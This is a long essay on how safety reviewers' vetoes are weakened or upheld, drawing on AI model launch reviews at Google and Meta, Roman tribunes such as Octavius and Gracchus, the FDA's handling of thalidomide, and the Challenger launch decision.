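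Google eased the restriction two weeks later, opening Argon to paying developers and businesses and to subscribers of its Pro and Ultra plans, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. The cheaper plan cost $20 a month in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. People using the free version of Gemini still had to wait.

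Google had said in September that paying developers and Ultra subscribers would get access next, so the restriction looks more like a planned stage of the launch than the result of an objection. It may still have been useful, since Google promised to improve Argon's safeguards using feedback from early testers, and two weeks is long enough to fix some problems. Judging whether the delay was a real constraint would require knowing what Google changed in that time, and whether it would have postponed the wider release if testers had kept getting past the safeguards. OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch.

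According to Argon's model card, a shorter document that accompanies the safety report, adversarial testing results "satisfied required launch thresholds". If Google sets those thresholds before testing, they could help reviewers a lot, because a tester who finds that a model misses one would not have to persuade anyone that the problem is serious. But thezvi sees a trend at all three leading companies towards running many tests and then judging the results as a whole. He thinks their decisions so far have been reasonable, but that this approach fails if the people in charge do not take safety seriously. It also gives a dissenting reviewer fewer concrete grounds for objecting.

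### Meta's release decisions

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Meta among the twelve companies that have published a frontier safety framework. Under the first version of its framework, from February 2025, Meta would release a model with moderate risk, hold back one with high risk until safeguards had reduced the risk, and stop developing one with critical risk. Researchers inside and outside the company contributed to the risk assessment, and senior decision-makers reviewed it.

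On paper, a high-risk rating was enough to block a release, but the real power lay with whoever had the final say over the rating. If a researcher thought a model was high-risk and the senior reviewers thought it was moderate, Meta could release it without anyone having to override a rule or explain why the researcher's objection did not count.

The rating matters more at Meta than at most companies because Meta has published the weights of its Llama models and cannot recall the copies, so a reviewer who objects to releasing a model's weights has to win the argument before they are public. Google could still have narrowed access to Argon in October if a reviewer had lost an argument over it in September.

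Outsiders also learned little about how Meta assessed Llama 4, a model it released in April 2025. AI safety experts criticised the model card, which Fortune found similar in length and detail to a much-criticised one from Google. It is hard to tell from a short card whether internal reviewers raised concerns or whether Meta changed the model in response.

### How an objection loses force

Managers who can weaken a reviewer's objection early rarely need to reject it outright. The Bard dispute shows several ways an objection can be weakened, whether or not anyone at Google intended it.

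A company can begin to weaken a reviewer's veto by narrowing the question it asks. By Gennai's account, her reviewers' job was only to list the risks Bard posed, not to say whether Google should launch it. This division is defensible, because a launch has benefits as well as risks and safety staff may not be the best people to weigh them. But reviewers who have spent weeks testing a chatbot probably know better than a committee whether its safeguards work. Google could have asked them that question and still left the final decision to its senior leaders.

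Someone may reword a reviewer's finding before it reaches the committee. Suppose a reviewer writes, "Do not launch: 8 in 100 answers about medicine doses could seriously injure someone." A manager who finds this alarmist changes it to, "The chatbot sometimes gives inaccurate medical answers, and filters will reduce this." Both statements may be true, but the second omits how often the problem occurs, how serious it is, and that the reviewer objected to the launch. The Times's sources described something similar in the Bard evaluation, though Gennai disputes that she played down the risks.

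The more people a finding passes through, the more likely its recommendation is to be changed. If three managers handle the finding in turn and each has an 80% chance of leaving the recommendation intact, it reaches the committee intact only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), even if none of them is especially timid or dishonest.

Calling a launch an experiment can also weaken an objection. Gennai narrowed the reviewers' role in the Bard case on the grounds that the launch was an experiment. The label suggests that the stakes are low and that the company can easily stop, which is true if 50 testers have access but much less true if the public does. Google used the label again in March 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which its later model card lists as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". Google promoted the model as its most capable yet but released it without a safety report. Critics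 said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025). No reviewer is known to have objected to the release, so this case shows only that an "experimental" model can reach many users before the usual paperwork appears.

A better rule would define an experiment by who can use the model. Google's current framework partly does this. It lets the company skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, with the example of a release to a small number of trusted testers, but the governance function must still find the risk acceptable. Under a rule limited to such releases, Argon's first two weeks might have qualified as an experiment, but Bard's public launch would not have.

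Finally, a reviewer may learn of the decision only afterwards, as OpenAI and Microsoft's safety board reportedly did with the Bing test in India. The reviewer then has to persuade the company to withdraw a product that people are already using and to admit a mistake.

A company could prevent much of the rewording by sending the reviewers' own text to the people who decide, with the manager's corrections attached as separate comments. Under its policy, Anthropic does something like this by sending staff criticism to the board and the trust along with the risk report. Reviewers sometimes get things wrong, and Gennai may have been right about the assumptions she corrected. Google's committee could have judged that for itself if it had seen both versions. It might still have launched Bard on the same day, but its members would have known they were overruling two reviewers.

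## The tribunes of the Roman Republic

A tribune of the Roman Republic objected aloud and in person, unlike the Google reviewers who objected to Bard, who had to rely on their manager to pass the objection on. The official facing the tribune was supposed to stop at once. From the middle of the fifth century BC, Rome had ten tribunes, each serving for a year. They commanded no troops, but any one of them could block a bill, a decree of the Senate, or an order from a consul, one of the two officials who led the state and its armies for a year.

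### How a tribune could stop a consul

According to Roman tradition, the office began with a strike in 494 BC. The plebeians, the citizens outside Rome's hereditary nobility, were deep in debt and had little protection against the consuls, so they withdrew to a hill outside the city, later called the Sacred Mount. Appian's *The Civil Wars* adds that they had been on their way to a war and were armed, but did not use their weapons. Rome could hardly fight without them, so the Senate negotiated. According to Livy's *Ab urbe condita*, the two sides agreed that the plebeians would have their own officials, who would be inviolable and could protect them against the consuls, and that no member of the nobility could hold the post.

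The plebeians enforced this agreement themselves. According to the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen (reproduced by Ellopos), each man swore, for himself and his descendants, to protect the tribunes from all harm. Anyone who laid hands on a tribune became *sacer*, forfeit to the gods, and a plebeian could kill him without punishment.

If a consul ordered his attendants to seize a man for debt, the man could shout for a tribune, who could walk over and forbid the arrest. The attendants could then reach the debtor only by pushing the tribune aside, in front of a crowd that had sworn to kill anyone who did so. The oath protected only the tribune's body, but it helped enforce his decisions because an official who wanted to defy one usually had to get past him first.

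This also explains the limits of the power. A tribune had to be present, so that anyone who defied him would have to push him aside. His power ended about a mile outside the city, where he could no longer count on a crowd of plebeians, so a general on campaign could ignore him. After a year he became an ordinary citizen again, and his enemies could retaliate against him.

Within those limits, one tribune's objection was enough even if the other nine disagreed, so a consul who wanted to be sure of avoiding a veto had to win over all ten. If each tribune independently had a one in ten chance of being willing to block a particular bill, at least one would be willing about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10).

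The early part of this history is unreliable. Livy wrote more than four centuries after the strike, and he concedes that his sources disagreed on whether the plebeians first had two tribunes or five, and on who some of them were. He also writes that by 449 BC Romans had almost forgotten that tribunes were inviolable, and revived the idea with old religious rites and a new law. The jurists he cites held that this law only outlawed the tribunes' attackers and did not make the tribunes sacrosanct. The protection may have lapsed because people stopped enforcing it, or later writers may have given it a longer history than it had. The evidence is much better for the second century BC, when the Greek historian Polybius lived in Rome and described how its government worked.

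### Octavius and Gracchus, 133 BC

The most famous dispute over a tribune's veto was between two tribunes. Tiberius Gracchus took office in 133 BC with a plan to redistribute public land. Rome had taken this land from defeated enemies, and rich families had leased it for so long that they treated it as their own. Gracchus's bill enforced an old limit of 500 *iugera* (about 311 acres) per person and gave the rest to poor citizens in small plots they could not sell.

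Gracchus was a grandson of Scipio Africanus, the general who defeated Hannibal, but he had helped negotiate a humiliating treaty in Spain that damaged his career. The historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Collections* (2025) that Gracchus needed a big success in his one year as tribune.

The landowners turned to another tribune, Marcus Octavius, who was a friend of Gracchus but also held a lot of public land. Octavius vetoed the bill. Plutarch's *The Life of Tiberius Gracchus* (1921 translation) describes how Gracchus tried to overcome the veto. He offered to cover Octavius's losses with his own money. When Octavius refused, Gracchus forbade all other officials to do any public business until the bill came to a vote, and he sealed the treasury so nobody could pay money in or take it out. On the day of the vote, the bill's opponents stole the voting urns. Two former consuls then persuaded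 Gracchus to take the dispute to the Senate, which failed to settle it.

Gracchus told Octavius that one of them would have to leave office, and offered to face a vote first. Octavius declined, so Gracchus asked the assembly to remove him. Citizens voted in 35 groups called tribes, and 18 made a majority. When 17 had voted for removal, Gracchus stopped the count, embraced Octavius and begged him to give way. Plutarch writes that Octavius wept, looked at the rich men standing together, and told Gracchus to do as he pleased. The next tribe voted for removal, and Octavius lost his office. One of Gracchus's freedmen dragged him off the platform, and the crowd tore out the eyes of a servant who was shielding him. Appian writes instead that Octavius slipped away unnoticed. The assembly then passed the land bill.

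That summer Gracchus stood for a second consecutive term because he feared what would happen to him as a private citizen. His opponents objected that this was illegal and said he wanted to be king. When the election turned violent, Scipio Nasica, Rome's chief priest, led senators to the assembly, and they beat Gracchus to death with pieces of broken benches. Plutarch reports that one of Gracchus's fellow tribunes struck the first blow, and that more than 300 other people died.

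Gracchus was still a tribune, so the plebeians were supposed to kill anyone who touched him. But many of his strongest supporters were away bringing in the harvest, and both Plutarch and Appian write that the crowd gave way to the senators out of respect for their rank. Nobody carried out the penalty afterwards. The Senate sent Nasica to Asia for his own safety, and he died there. The oath could deter an official who feared the crowd, but it protected a tribune much less against a large group of senators whom the crowd feared or respected.

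Plutarch and Appian both wrote in the second century AD, and Livy's account of these years survives only in brief summaries. Devereaux warns that Plutarch and Appian both favoured Gracchus and that Plutarch was writing moral essays. Details such as Octavius's tears therefore deserve little weight. But the two agree on Octavius's veto, the vote to remove him and the killing of Gracchus.

### Could the people remove a tribune for his veto?

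According to Plutarch, many of Gracchus's own supporters disliked his deposing Octavius, so he defended it in a speech. He argued that a tribune is inviolable only because he serves the people. In his view, a tribune who tried to burn down the naval arsenal would still be a tribune, though a bad one, but a man who took away the people's power to vote would no longer be a tribune at all. He also argued that if the tribes could give a man the office, they could take it back. He pointed out that the Vestal Virgins, who were priestesses, were sacred too, yet the Romans buried them alive if they broke their vows.

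Polybius's description of the office supports Gracchus. According to Russell (2015), *The tribunate of the plebs as a magistracy of crisis*, Polybius held that tribunes must always obey the people's wishes. If so, Octavius had used a power meant to protect the plebeians against them. Russell also mentions the modern historian Ernst Badian's view that the real break with tradition was Octavius's veto, not the land bill. Devereaux similarly argues that tribunes had traditionally used the veto to delay a bill, whereas Octavius meant to block this one permanently.

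Frare (2021), in *Tribuno contro tribuno*, questions whether the removal was unconstitutional. Rome had no written constitution that forbade it. The people approved it, and no tribune, not even Octavius, vetoed the vote. Later Romans treated it as a valid precedent, since they removed other officials the same way.

The best reply to Gracchus came from Titus Annius, a senator with a poor reputation but a gift for debate. He asked Gracchus to imagine trying to disgrace him, and another tribune coming to his defence when he appealed for help. If that made Gracchus angry, would he remove that tribune as well? Plutarch writes that Gracchus, normally a quick speaker, had no answer.

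The question was difficult because a tribune whom the majority can remove as soon as he objects can block only what the majority does not want very much. He could still protect a popular debtor from a hated consul, but he might not be able to protect somebody as disliked as Annius, whom a majority might happily see punished. By the usual reading, Octavius also had the law on his side. Mommsen thought Octavius's constitutional right to veto a colleague's proposal was beyond doubt.

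The disagreement is about whether a tribune is the people's agent or is meant to judge independently whether something should go ahead. The people can dismiss an agent who stops doing what they want, but dismissing a tribune for his judgement would undermine the independence his job requires. Roman tribunes were partly both, so each side could make a respectable case.

But even if the people could dismiss a tribune, there is good reason to object to how Gracchus did it. Octavius had blocked Gracchus's bill, and Gracchus himself called and ran the vote to remove him, then passed the bill once he was gone. A safer rule would have let the people remove Octavius but kept his veto in force until the end of the year, so that nobody could use a removal to get a blocked bill through.

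Gracchus could also have waited. Mommsen notes that earlier reformers tended to reintroduce a vetoed proposal each year until public pressure overcame the resistance. Octavius would have left office within months. But Gracchus's own term was ending too, and the landowners needed only one of the next ten tribunes to veto the reform again. If Gracchus had waited, he might have lost the credit for the reform, or the reform itself. Waiting would probably still have been better for the tribunate, because the precedent he set made the veto much easier to break.

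The removal of the tribune Octavius in 133 BC made later vetoes easier to overcome, as a vote in 67 BC showed. The tribune Aulus Gabinius proposed a sweeping military command against pirates, intended for the general Pompey, and another tribune, Lucius Trebellius, vetoed it. Gabinius started a vote to remove him. According to the ancient commentator Asconius, Trebellius held out until 17 tribes had voted against him, and then withdrew his veto. He gave in because he knew what had happened to Octavius.

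### Obstruction

Some tribunes halted parts of the government to get their way, which makes Gracchus's impatience easier to understand. According to tradition, the tribunes Licinius and Sextius blocked the election of Rome's annual officials in the 370s BC and kept returning to office until the nobility agreed that one consul each year would be a plebeian. Gracchus did much the same when he shut down public business and the treasury to save his land bill. A stoppage like this puts pressure on opponents, but it also harms everyone who needs a court or is waiting for the state to pay them.

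The Senate also learned to use the veto. Ten years after Gracchus's death, his younger brother Gaius became tribune with a larger reform programme. The Senate persuaded another tribune, Livius Drusus, to veto Gaius's laws. Appian writes that Drusus did not tell the people why, because a tribune did not have to give reasons. The senators also let Drusus found twelve colonies, which made him popular, and the plebeians began to scoff at Gaius's proposals. The Senate had gained a veto without changing any rules. The arrangement would have been harder to hide if Drusus had had to explain his veto in public.

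Cicero, who served as consul in 63 BC, was unsure whether the tribunate was worth having. In his dialogue on the laws, the character based on his brother calls it "born in sedition and for sedition". The character based on Cicero answers that a tribune is more careful than an angry crowd because he has his own safety and reputation to consider. Russell suspects that Cicero found his brother's side more convincing than he admitted, partly because a hostile tribune had harmed him.

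Russell also warns against trusting the ancient picture of the late Republic as a series of crises caused by tribunes. Appian and others wrote under the emperors, knew that the Republic had fallen, and chose their material accordingly. Many tribunes served their year without a constitutional crisis or a violent death. Polybius thought that the threat of a veto pushed the Senate to take account of what the people wanted. Such compromises would seldom appear in a history of civil wars, so the surviving record probably overstates how often the veto led to deadlock.

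### From Sulla to Augustus

In 81 BC the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla, who had made himself dictator after winning a civil war, barred former tribunes from every other office. Until then, an ambitious Roman could use a year as tribune as a step towards the consulship. After the bar, able candidates stayed away. This would have weakened the veto even if Sulla had changed nothing else, because it tended to leave the office to people with less ability or standing. A company may similarly appoint milder reviewers once reviewers can block a launch.

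Gaius Gracchus had earlier proposed a narrower penalty than Sulla's, which applied to anyone who had served as tribune. Plutarch's *Life of Caius Gracchus* describes a bill to bar anyone the people had removed from office from holding office again. It was aimed at Octavius, whom the people had removed for using his veto against their wishes, and Gaius later withdrew it.

Sulla also took away the tribunes' power to propose laws. It is less clear how far he limited their vetoes, because Julius Caesar later claimed that Sulla had left the veto alone, and Caesar had his own reasons for saying so. The Romans repealed the ban on former tribunes holding higher office in 75 BC, and the consuls Pompey and Crassus restored the tribunes' other powers in 70 BC.

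The restored veto failed in January 49 BC. Caesar was then governor of Gaul, and most of the Senate backed a motion ordering him to disband his army by a fixed date or be treated as an enemy of the state. Two tribunes who supported him, Mark Antony and Quintus Cassius, vetoed it. Caesar writes in *On the Civil Wars* that the senators immediately began debating the veto. Within days they passed their emergency decree, which told Rome's officials to make sure the state came to no harm, and the two tribunes fled to Caesar. The Senate had treated the emergency as a reason to disregard the veto, without abolishing it.

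Caesar's account is self-serving, and the senators had reason to object, because Antony and Cassius were using a power meant to protect citizens from military commanders to help one keep his army. But ignoring the veto gave Caesar an excellent excuse for war. According to Raaflaub's *Zum politischen Wirken der caesarfreundlichen Volkstribunen am Vorabend des Bürgerkrieges* (1974), news of the tribunes' expulsion reached Caesar at Ravenna on 10 January. He marched the following night. By his own account, he complained to his soldiers that his enemies had suppressed the tribunes' veto by force, and the soldiers shouted that they would defend him and the tribunes.

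About three months later, Caesar was in Rome and wanted the state's reserve funds. A tribune named Metellus tried to stop him, citing the laws against it. In *Plutarch's Lives* (1919 translation), Caesar replies that arms and laws have different seasons, and tells Metellus to get out of the way. When Metellus persisted, Caesar threatened to kill him, and Metellus gave up. He had met the requirements of his office by coming in person, inside the city, and objecting to a specific act. But Caesar had an army, and he evidently did not expect a crowd to avenge one tribune. In 44 BC, as dictator, Caesar had two other tribunes removed from office after they opposed him, so Gracchus's precedent was now useful to a ruler.

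Caesar's heir, Augustus, found a more lasting solution. In 23 BC the Senate gave him the powers of a tribune without the office, which he could not legally hold because he was a patrician. Tribunes had to step down after a year, but Augustus could veto any official's act and propose laws for as long as he lived. He also controlled most of the army, so the tribunes' powers now belonged to the kind of military commander that the plebeians had wanted tribunes to protect them from.

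Ten tribunes still took office each year under Augustus. They could formally object to what he did, but they would have been opposing a man who had the same powers, no fixed end to his term, and command of the legions. Later emperors routinely took the tribunes' powers and sometimes shared them with a chosen successor. Sulla's restrictions on the tribunes had given his opponents something specific to repeal, and they did so within eleven years. Augustus did not abolish anything, so nobody had a lost right to demand back. Rome seems to have had tribunes as late as the fifth century AD.

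## Thalidomide and Challenger: who had to prove what

In 1960, a company could sell a new drug in the United States after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted, much as a Roman consul could go ahead unless a tribune objected. Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, still kept thalidomide, a sedative that causes severe birth defects, off the American market. The default before a space shuttle launch in 1986 was much stricter, because every major contractor had to certify that its hardware was ready to fly. Yet NASA launched the shuttle Challenger the morning after the engineers who worked on its booster rockets had advised against it, and all seven astronauts died.

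The rules on paper favoured the drug company and the worried engineers, but both lost. The outcome depended more on who had the burden of proof. Kelsey made the company show that its drug was safe, while the engineers ended up trying to show that the launch was unsafe.

### The 60-day rule

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and licensed it to Richardson-Merrell for the American market, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). By 1960 the drug was on sale in Canada and across Europe and South America, Bren (2001) writes in the FDA's magazine. In September 1960, Merrell applied to sell it in the United States.

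Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, had joined the FDA on 1 August. In a memoir published by the FDA, she recalls that her supervisors assigned her the thalidomide application because she was new and they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill.

A 1938 law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The agency then had 60 days to object. If it didn't, even because it forgot, the drug was approved automatically. Staff got a reminder on the 59th day of every application, and Kelsey understood that a drug had once been approved because somebody missed the deadline.

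A reviewer who had doubts could declare the application incomplete. The company then had to send more data, and a new 60-day period began. A reviewer could therefore delay a drug for as long as the company failed to answer their questions, without formally rejecting it.

To use this power, the reviewer had to list specific deficiencies, and Kelsey thought it unsporting to ignore an application for two months and then call it incomplete at the last moment. But the power was easy to use, because a medical officer, a chemist and a pharmacologist each examined the application, and a serious gap in any one area was enough to hold it.

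### Kelsey's questions

All three reviewers found problems with the thalidomide application. Kelsey thought most of the roughly 30 doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, which might be the only reason they survived huge doses. A patient who absorbed more might be harmed.

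On 10 November 1960, just as the first 60 days ran out, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. Without that letter, Merrell could have started selling the drug a year before anyone publicly linked it to birth defects.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell about it. The company's representative, Joseph Murray, had seen the letter at about the same time but had not mentioned it in his first phone calls with her. In May Kelsey wrote to him that Merrell seemed to have known about the nerve damage and had not been forthright about it. Murray thought her letter slightly libelous.

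The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy, because a drug that could harm an adult's nerves in a few months might harm a fetus over nine. During the war she had found that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine, an antimalarial drug, and doctors at the FDA were already worried about several other drugs that harmed newborns. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. It offered to print a warning on the label but would not run a longer study.

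Murray argued that the drug was so widely used that somebody would have noticed any problem. If Kelsey had needed to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, she would probably have lost. She later admitted that her objections were largely theoretical and that she was very surprised by the news of the deformities. But Merrell had to prove that the drug was safe, and a lack of reported problems is weak evidence when nobody has looked for them. In September 1961 Merrell brought its own investigators to a meeting to press its case. When someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, the investigators realised that there was no data and stopped criticising the FDA.

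Murray phoned, wrote and visited repeatedly. In UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, an FDA historian says that drug companies could lobby the agency in those days, but that Merrell "took it up a notch". Company representatives told Kelsey that they wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. Murray also complained to her superiors that she was unreasonable and nit-picking.

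Her superiors did not give in to the pressure. Ralph Smith, who had recruited her, joined her in a meeting with Murray about the nerve damage, and she kept the application. But their support had limits. Kelsey wrote a memo asking the agency to pay more attention to companies that exerted too much pressure, because a reviewer who did not want to quit might yield. She seems to have been told that pressure came with the job. She later remarked that an experienced bureaucrat would not have written such a memo.

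Kelsey's superiors mostly helped by leaving the decision to her. The medical officer also signed the FDA's letters to companies. A superior who wanted to approve thalidomide would have had to persuade Kelsey or openly replace her, and would then also have had to answer the chemist's and the pharmacologist's objections.

On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug in Germany. Merrell withdrew its American application the following March.

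### What the refusal did not cover

Bren puts the worldwide toll at more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. The FDA found 17 affected children in the United States. Kelsey recalled that about ten of their mothers had taken pills from Merrell's American trials and the others had got the drug abroad. She did not believe the count was complete, partly because nobody knew how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug had caused.

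The American cases from the trials show a gap in her power. She could hold back sales, but a company did not need the FDA's approval to give an unapproved drug to doctors for testing. Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women. Some of the doctors heard that the drug would soon go on sale and that they did not need to bother much with records. A veto that covers an AI model's release but not the company's own use of it has a similar gap.

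The FDA did not know how many doctors had the drug until it got the full list in late April 1962. The application had named 30 or 40 investigators, and Merrell's first warning, in December 1961, went only to about that many. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that the American public learned of the danger only in the summer of 1962, more than half a year after Merrell and the FDA first heard of it.

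### The 1962 law and the cost of caution

The publicity revived a drug bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been promoting for years, and President Kennedy signed it in October 1962. The law reversed the default, so a new drug now stays off the market if a reviewer fails to act. Under the current wording, in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016), nobody may sell a new drug across state lines "unless an approval" is in effect.

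The law also required companies to show that a drug was effective, where before they had only had to show that it was safe. Doctors running trials had to get patients' informed consent, and companies had to report harmful reactions. The FDA gained control over the testing of unapproved drugs, which closed much of the gap that Merrell had used.

A regulator that waits for proof also keeps good drugs from patients. This harm is easy to overlook, because a person who dies for lack of a drug rarely knows that it could have existed. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure it in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law and compared that with the actual number. New drugs had averaged about 40 a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman blamed the law for nearly all of the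 fall. He concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net cost was like a tax of 5 to 10% on all drug purchases.

Critics questioned how much of the fall the law had caused. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser. They found that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's anyway, American rules account for roughly a further halving. FDA officials also argued that most of the missing drugs were minor variations on existing ones, and that important new medicines kept arriving at about the same rate.

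Peltzman's estimate is also weak evidence about the default rule itself. Most of the delay he measured probably came from the requirement to prove that a drug works, which takes large, slow trials. Congress could have ended automatic approval without adding that requirement. The new default changed little for a reviewer as attentive as Kelsey, since she could already restart the review period. It mattered mainly for applications that a busy agency might have missed.

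Whether to wait for proof depends on how much harm the delay does. Suppose a three-month study would reveal whether a drug has a hidden defect. There is a 2% chance of a defect, which would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed, so the study saves 100 lives on average. If the drug would save 10 people a month, the delay leads to 30 deaths and the study is clearly worthwhile. If the drug would save 50 a month, the delay leads to 150 deaths and the study does more harm than good. Thalidomide was an easy case by this standard because patients already had other sleeping pills. A reviewer deciding whether to hold back an AI model faces the same trade-off but usually has much less reliable estimates.

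### The evening before Challenger's launch

A delay would also have done little harm in January 1986. NASA planned to launch Challenger on the morning of Tuesday, January 28, after a night of hard frost. One of its managers expected morning temperatures in the fifties Fahrenheit by Thursday.

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two booster rockets in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them. Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint held in the burning gas. When the rocket ignited, pressure had to push the first ring into place within a fraction of a second. If the ring moved too slowly, hot gas could get past it, and by then the joint might have flexed so far that the second ring would not seal either. Cold made the rubber stiff. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into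 a crack instead of a sponge.

On Monday afternoon Thiokol's engineers heard the forecast and became alarmed. Their colleague Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project and was in Florida for the launch, asked them to recommend a minimum temperature. He said it should be an engineering decision, not a management one. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), led by former secretary of state William Rogers, later took sworn testimony from nearly everyone involved in what followed.

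At about 8:45 that evening, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference. Thiokol's evidence was mixed:

| Evidence | Temperature | What happened to the seals |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flight, January 1985 | 53°F at the O-rings, the coldest so far | Thick black soot got past the first ring in two joints |
| Shuttle flight, October 1985 | 75°F | Some soot got past, but less of it |
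| Ground firings of the motor | As low as 36°F outside | No leak |
| Small-scale tests with cold gas | 30°F | No sign that cold made a difference |
| Forecast for the launch | 26°F outside | Unknown |

Boisjoly had inspected the parts from both flights and thought the cold flight had come much closer to failure. McDonald told the group not to rely on the ground firings, because workers had filled holes in the putty that protected the seals before those tests, which they could not do before a flight. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. He had been trying since October to get better data on how cold rubber recovers its shape.

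Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, gave the company's recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Joe Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the boosters, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

NASA's managers did not like it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch if Thiokol objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch. By his own account, he may have said that under such a rule NASA might not be able to launch until April.

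Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the conversation in Utah took about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they realised they were not getting through. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

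The managers had technical reasons. In tests, O-rings had sealed even after engineers cut large pieces out of them, so the managers thought a ring could survive about three times the worst erosion they had seen. They also expected the second ring to seal if the first failed. But Boisjoly's main worry was that the cold would make both rings respond too late, which the tests of damaged rings did little to address.

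At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

### How the burden of proof moved

Before earlier launches, Marshall's reviewers had made Thiokol justify every defect. McDonald testified that they had hassled him over very minor ones, and that this was how it should be. That evening, he noticed that Thiokol was instead being asked to prove that it was not ready to launch. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the commission. He realised this only days later and regretted not having seen it at the time.

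Nobody announced this change, and most of the steps towards it were reasonable. Thiokol proposed a limit of 53°F. NASA asked why 53, a fair question because that was only the lowest temperature anyone had tried. NASA also pointed out that a warm flight had leaked, and the engineers conceded that their data did not prove that cold was the cause. By then the group was discussing whether Thiokol could defend its limit, and had mostly stopped asking whether anyone could show that the seals would work at 26°F.

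The managers in Utah eventually called the data inconclusive, which was accurate. Under the usual rule, inconclusive data should have stopped the launch, because Thiokol had to show that its rockets were ready. But they had slipped into requiring proof that the rockets were not ready, and under that rule the same data allowed the launch. McDonald was also puzzled that NASA would accept anything below 40°F, which he thought was the lowest temperature at which anyone had claimed the motor would work. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which would stay warm through a cold night in such a large motor. McDonald told him that this reading was absurd.

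The engineers could not have met the burden of proof even if they had been right. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held, so a prediction that the seals would fail in the cold would have been wrong for most of them. Suppose each of six joints independently had a one in six chance of failing. An engineer would have to admit that any particular joint would probably hold, even though the chance of losing at least one, and with it the shuttle, would be about two in three (1 − (5/6)^6 = 0.67).

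NASA's managers rejected much of this account. Hardy said the discussion was typical of many before it and everyone was free to speak. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. McDonald first testified that NASA "directed" the company to reassess its data, but was less sure when the commission asked again. Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him.

Hardy's promise not to launch over Thiokol's objection is the best point in NASA's favour. Thiokol still held what amounted to a veto at 10:30 that night, and its managers gave it up. The commission concluded, in its chapter on the decision, that they did so at Marshall's urging and "to accommodate a major customer". A veto is hard to use against a customer who buys nearly everything the veto holder makes. Kelsey had less formal power than Thiokol at the start of each 60-day period, but she did not depend on Merrell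 for her salary.

The same thing happened the next morning with Rockwell, which built the orbiter that carried the crew. Rockwell worried that ice on the launch tower might damage the orbiter, and its representative told NASA that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, took this as a reservation rather than a refusal and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but if a launch requires a contractor's approval, the contractor's failure to give that assurance should be enough to stop it. The ice did not cause the accident, but the commission still criticised NASA for appearing to require proof that the launch was unsafe.

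### The missing signature

Before the teleconference ended, Hardy asked Thiokol to put its new recommendation in writing and sign it. McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign. His supervisor, Kilminster, signed the page in Utah instead and faxed it to Florida shortly before midnight.

Accounts differ on whether Kilminster was really replacing McDonald. The Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* described McDonald as the person who usually signed the form, but Mulloy testified that Kilminster signed all such documents. McDonald was unsure, because he could not remember NASA asking for a written approval so late. In a 2016 interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021), he called his refusal "the smartest decision I ever made in my lifetime". He was more modest in 1986, when he testified that nobody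 had overruled him and that he had refused because the decision should come from the engineers in Utah who had the data.

McDonald's refusal had no effect on the launch, because NASA wanted a signature from Thiokol and it did not have to be his. The page that Kilminster signed and sent had nowhere to record that the company's representative at the launch site had declined to sign. If a rule had required the refusal and its reasons to accompany the document, Kilminster could still have signed, but the next person up would have known there was something to ask about.

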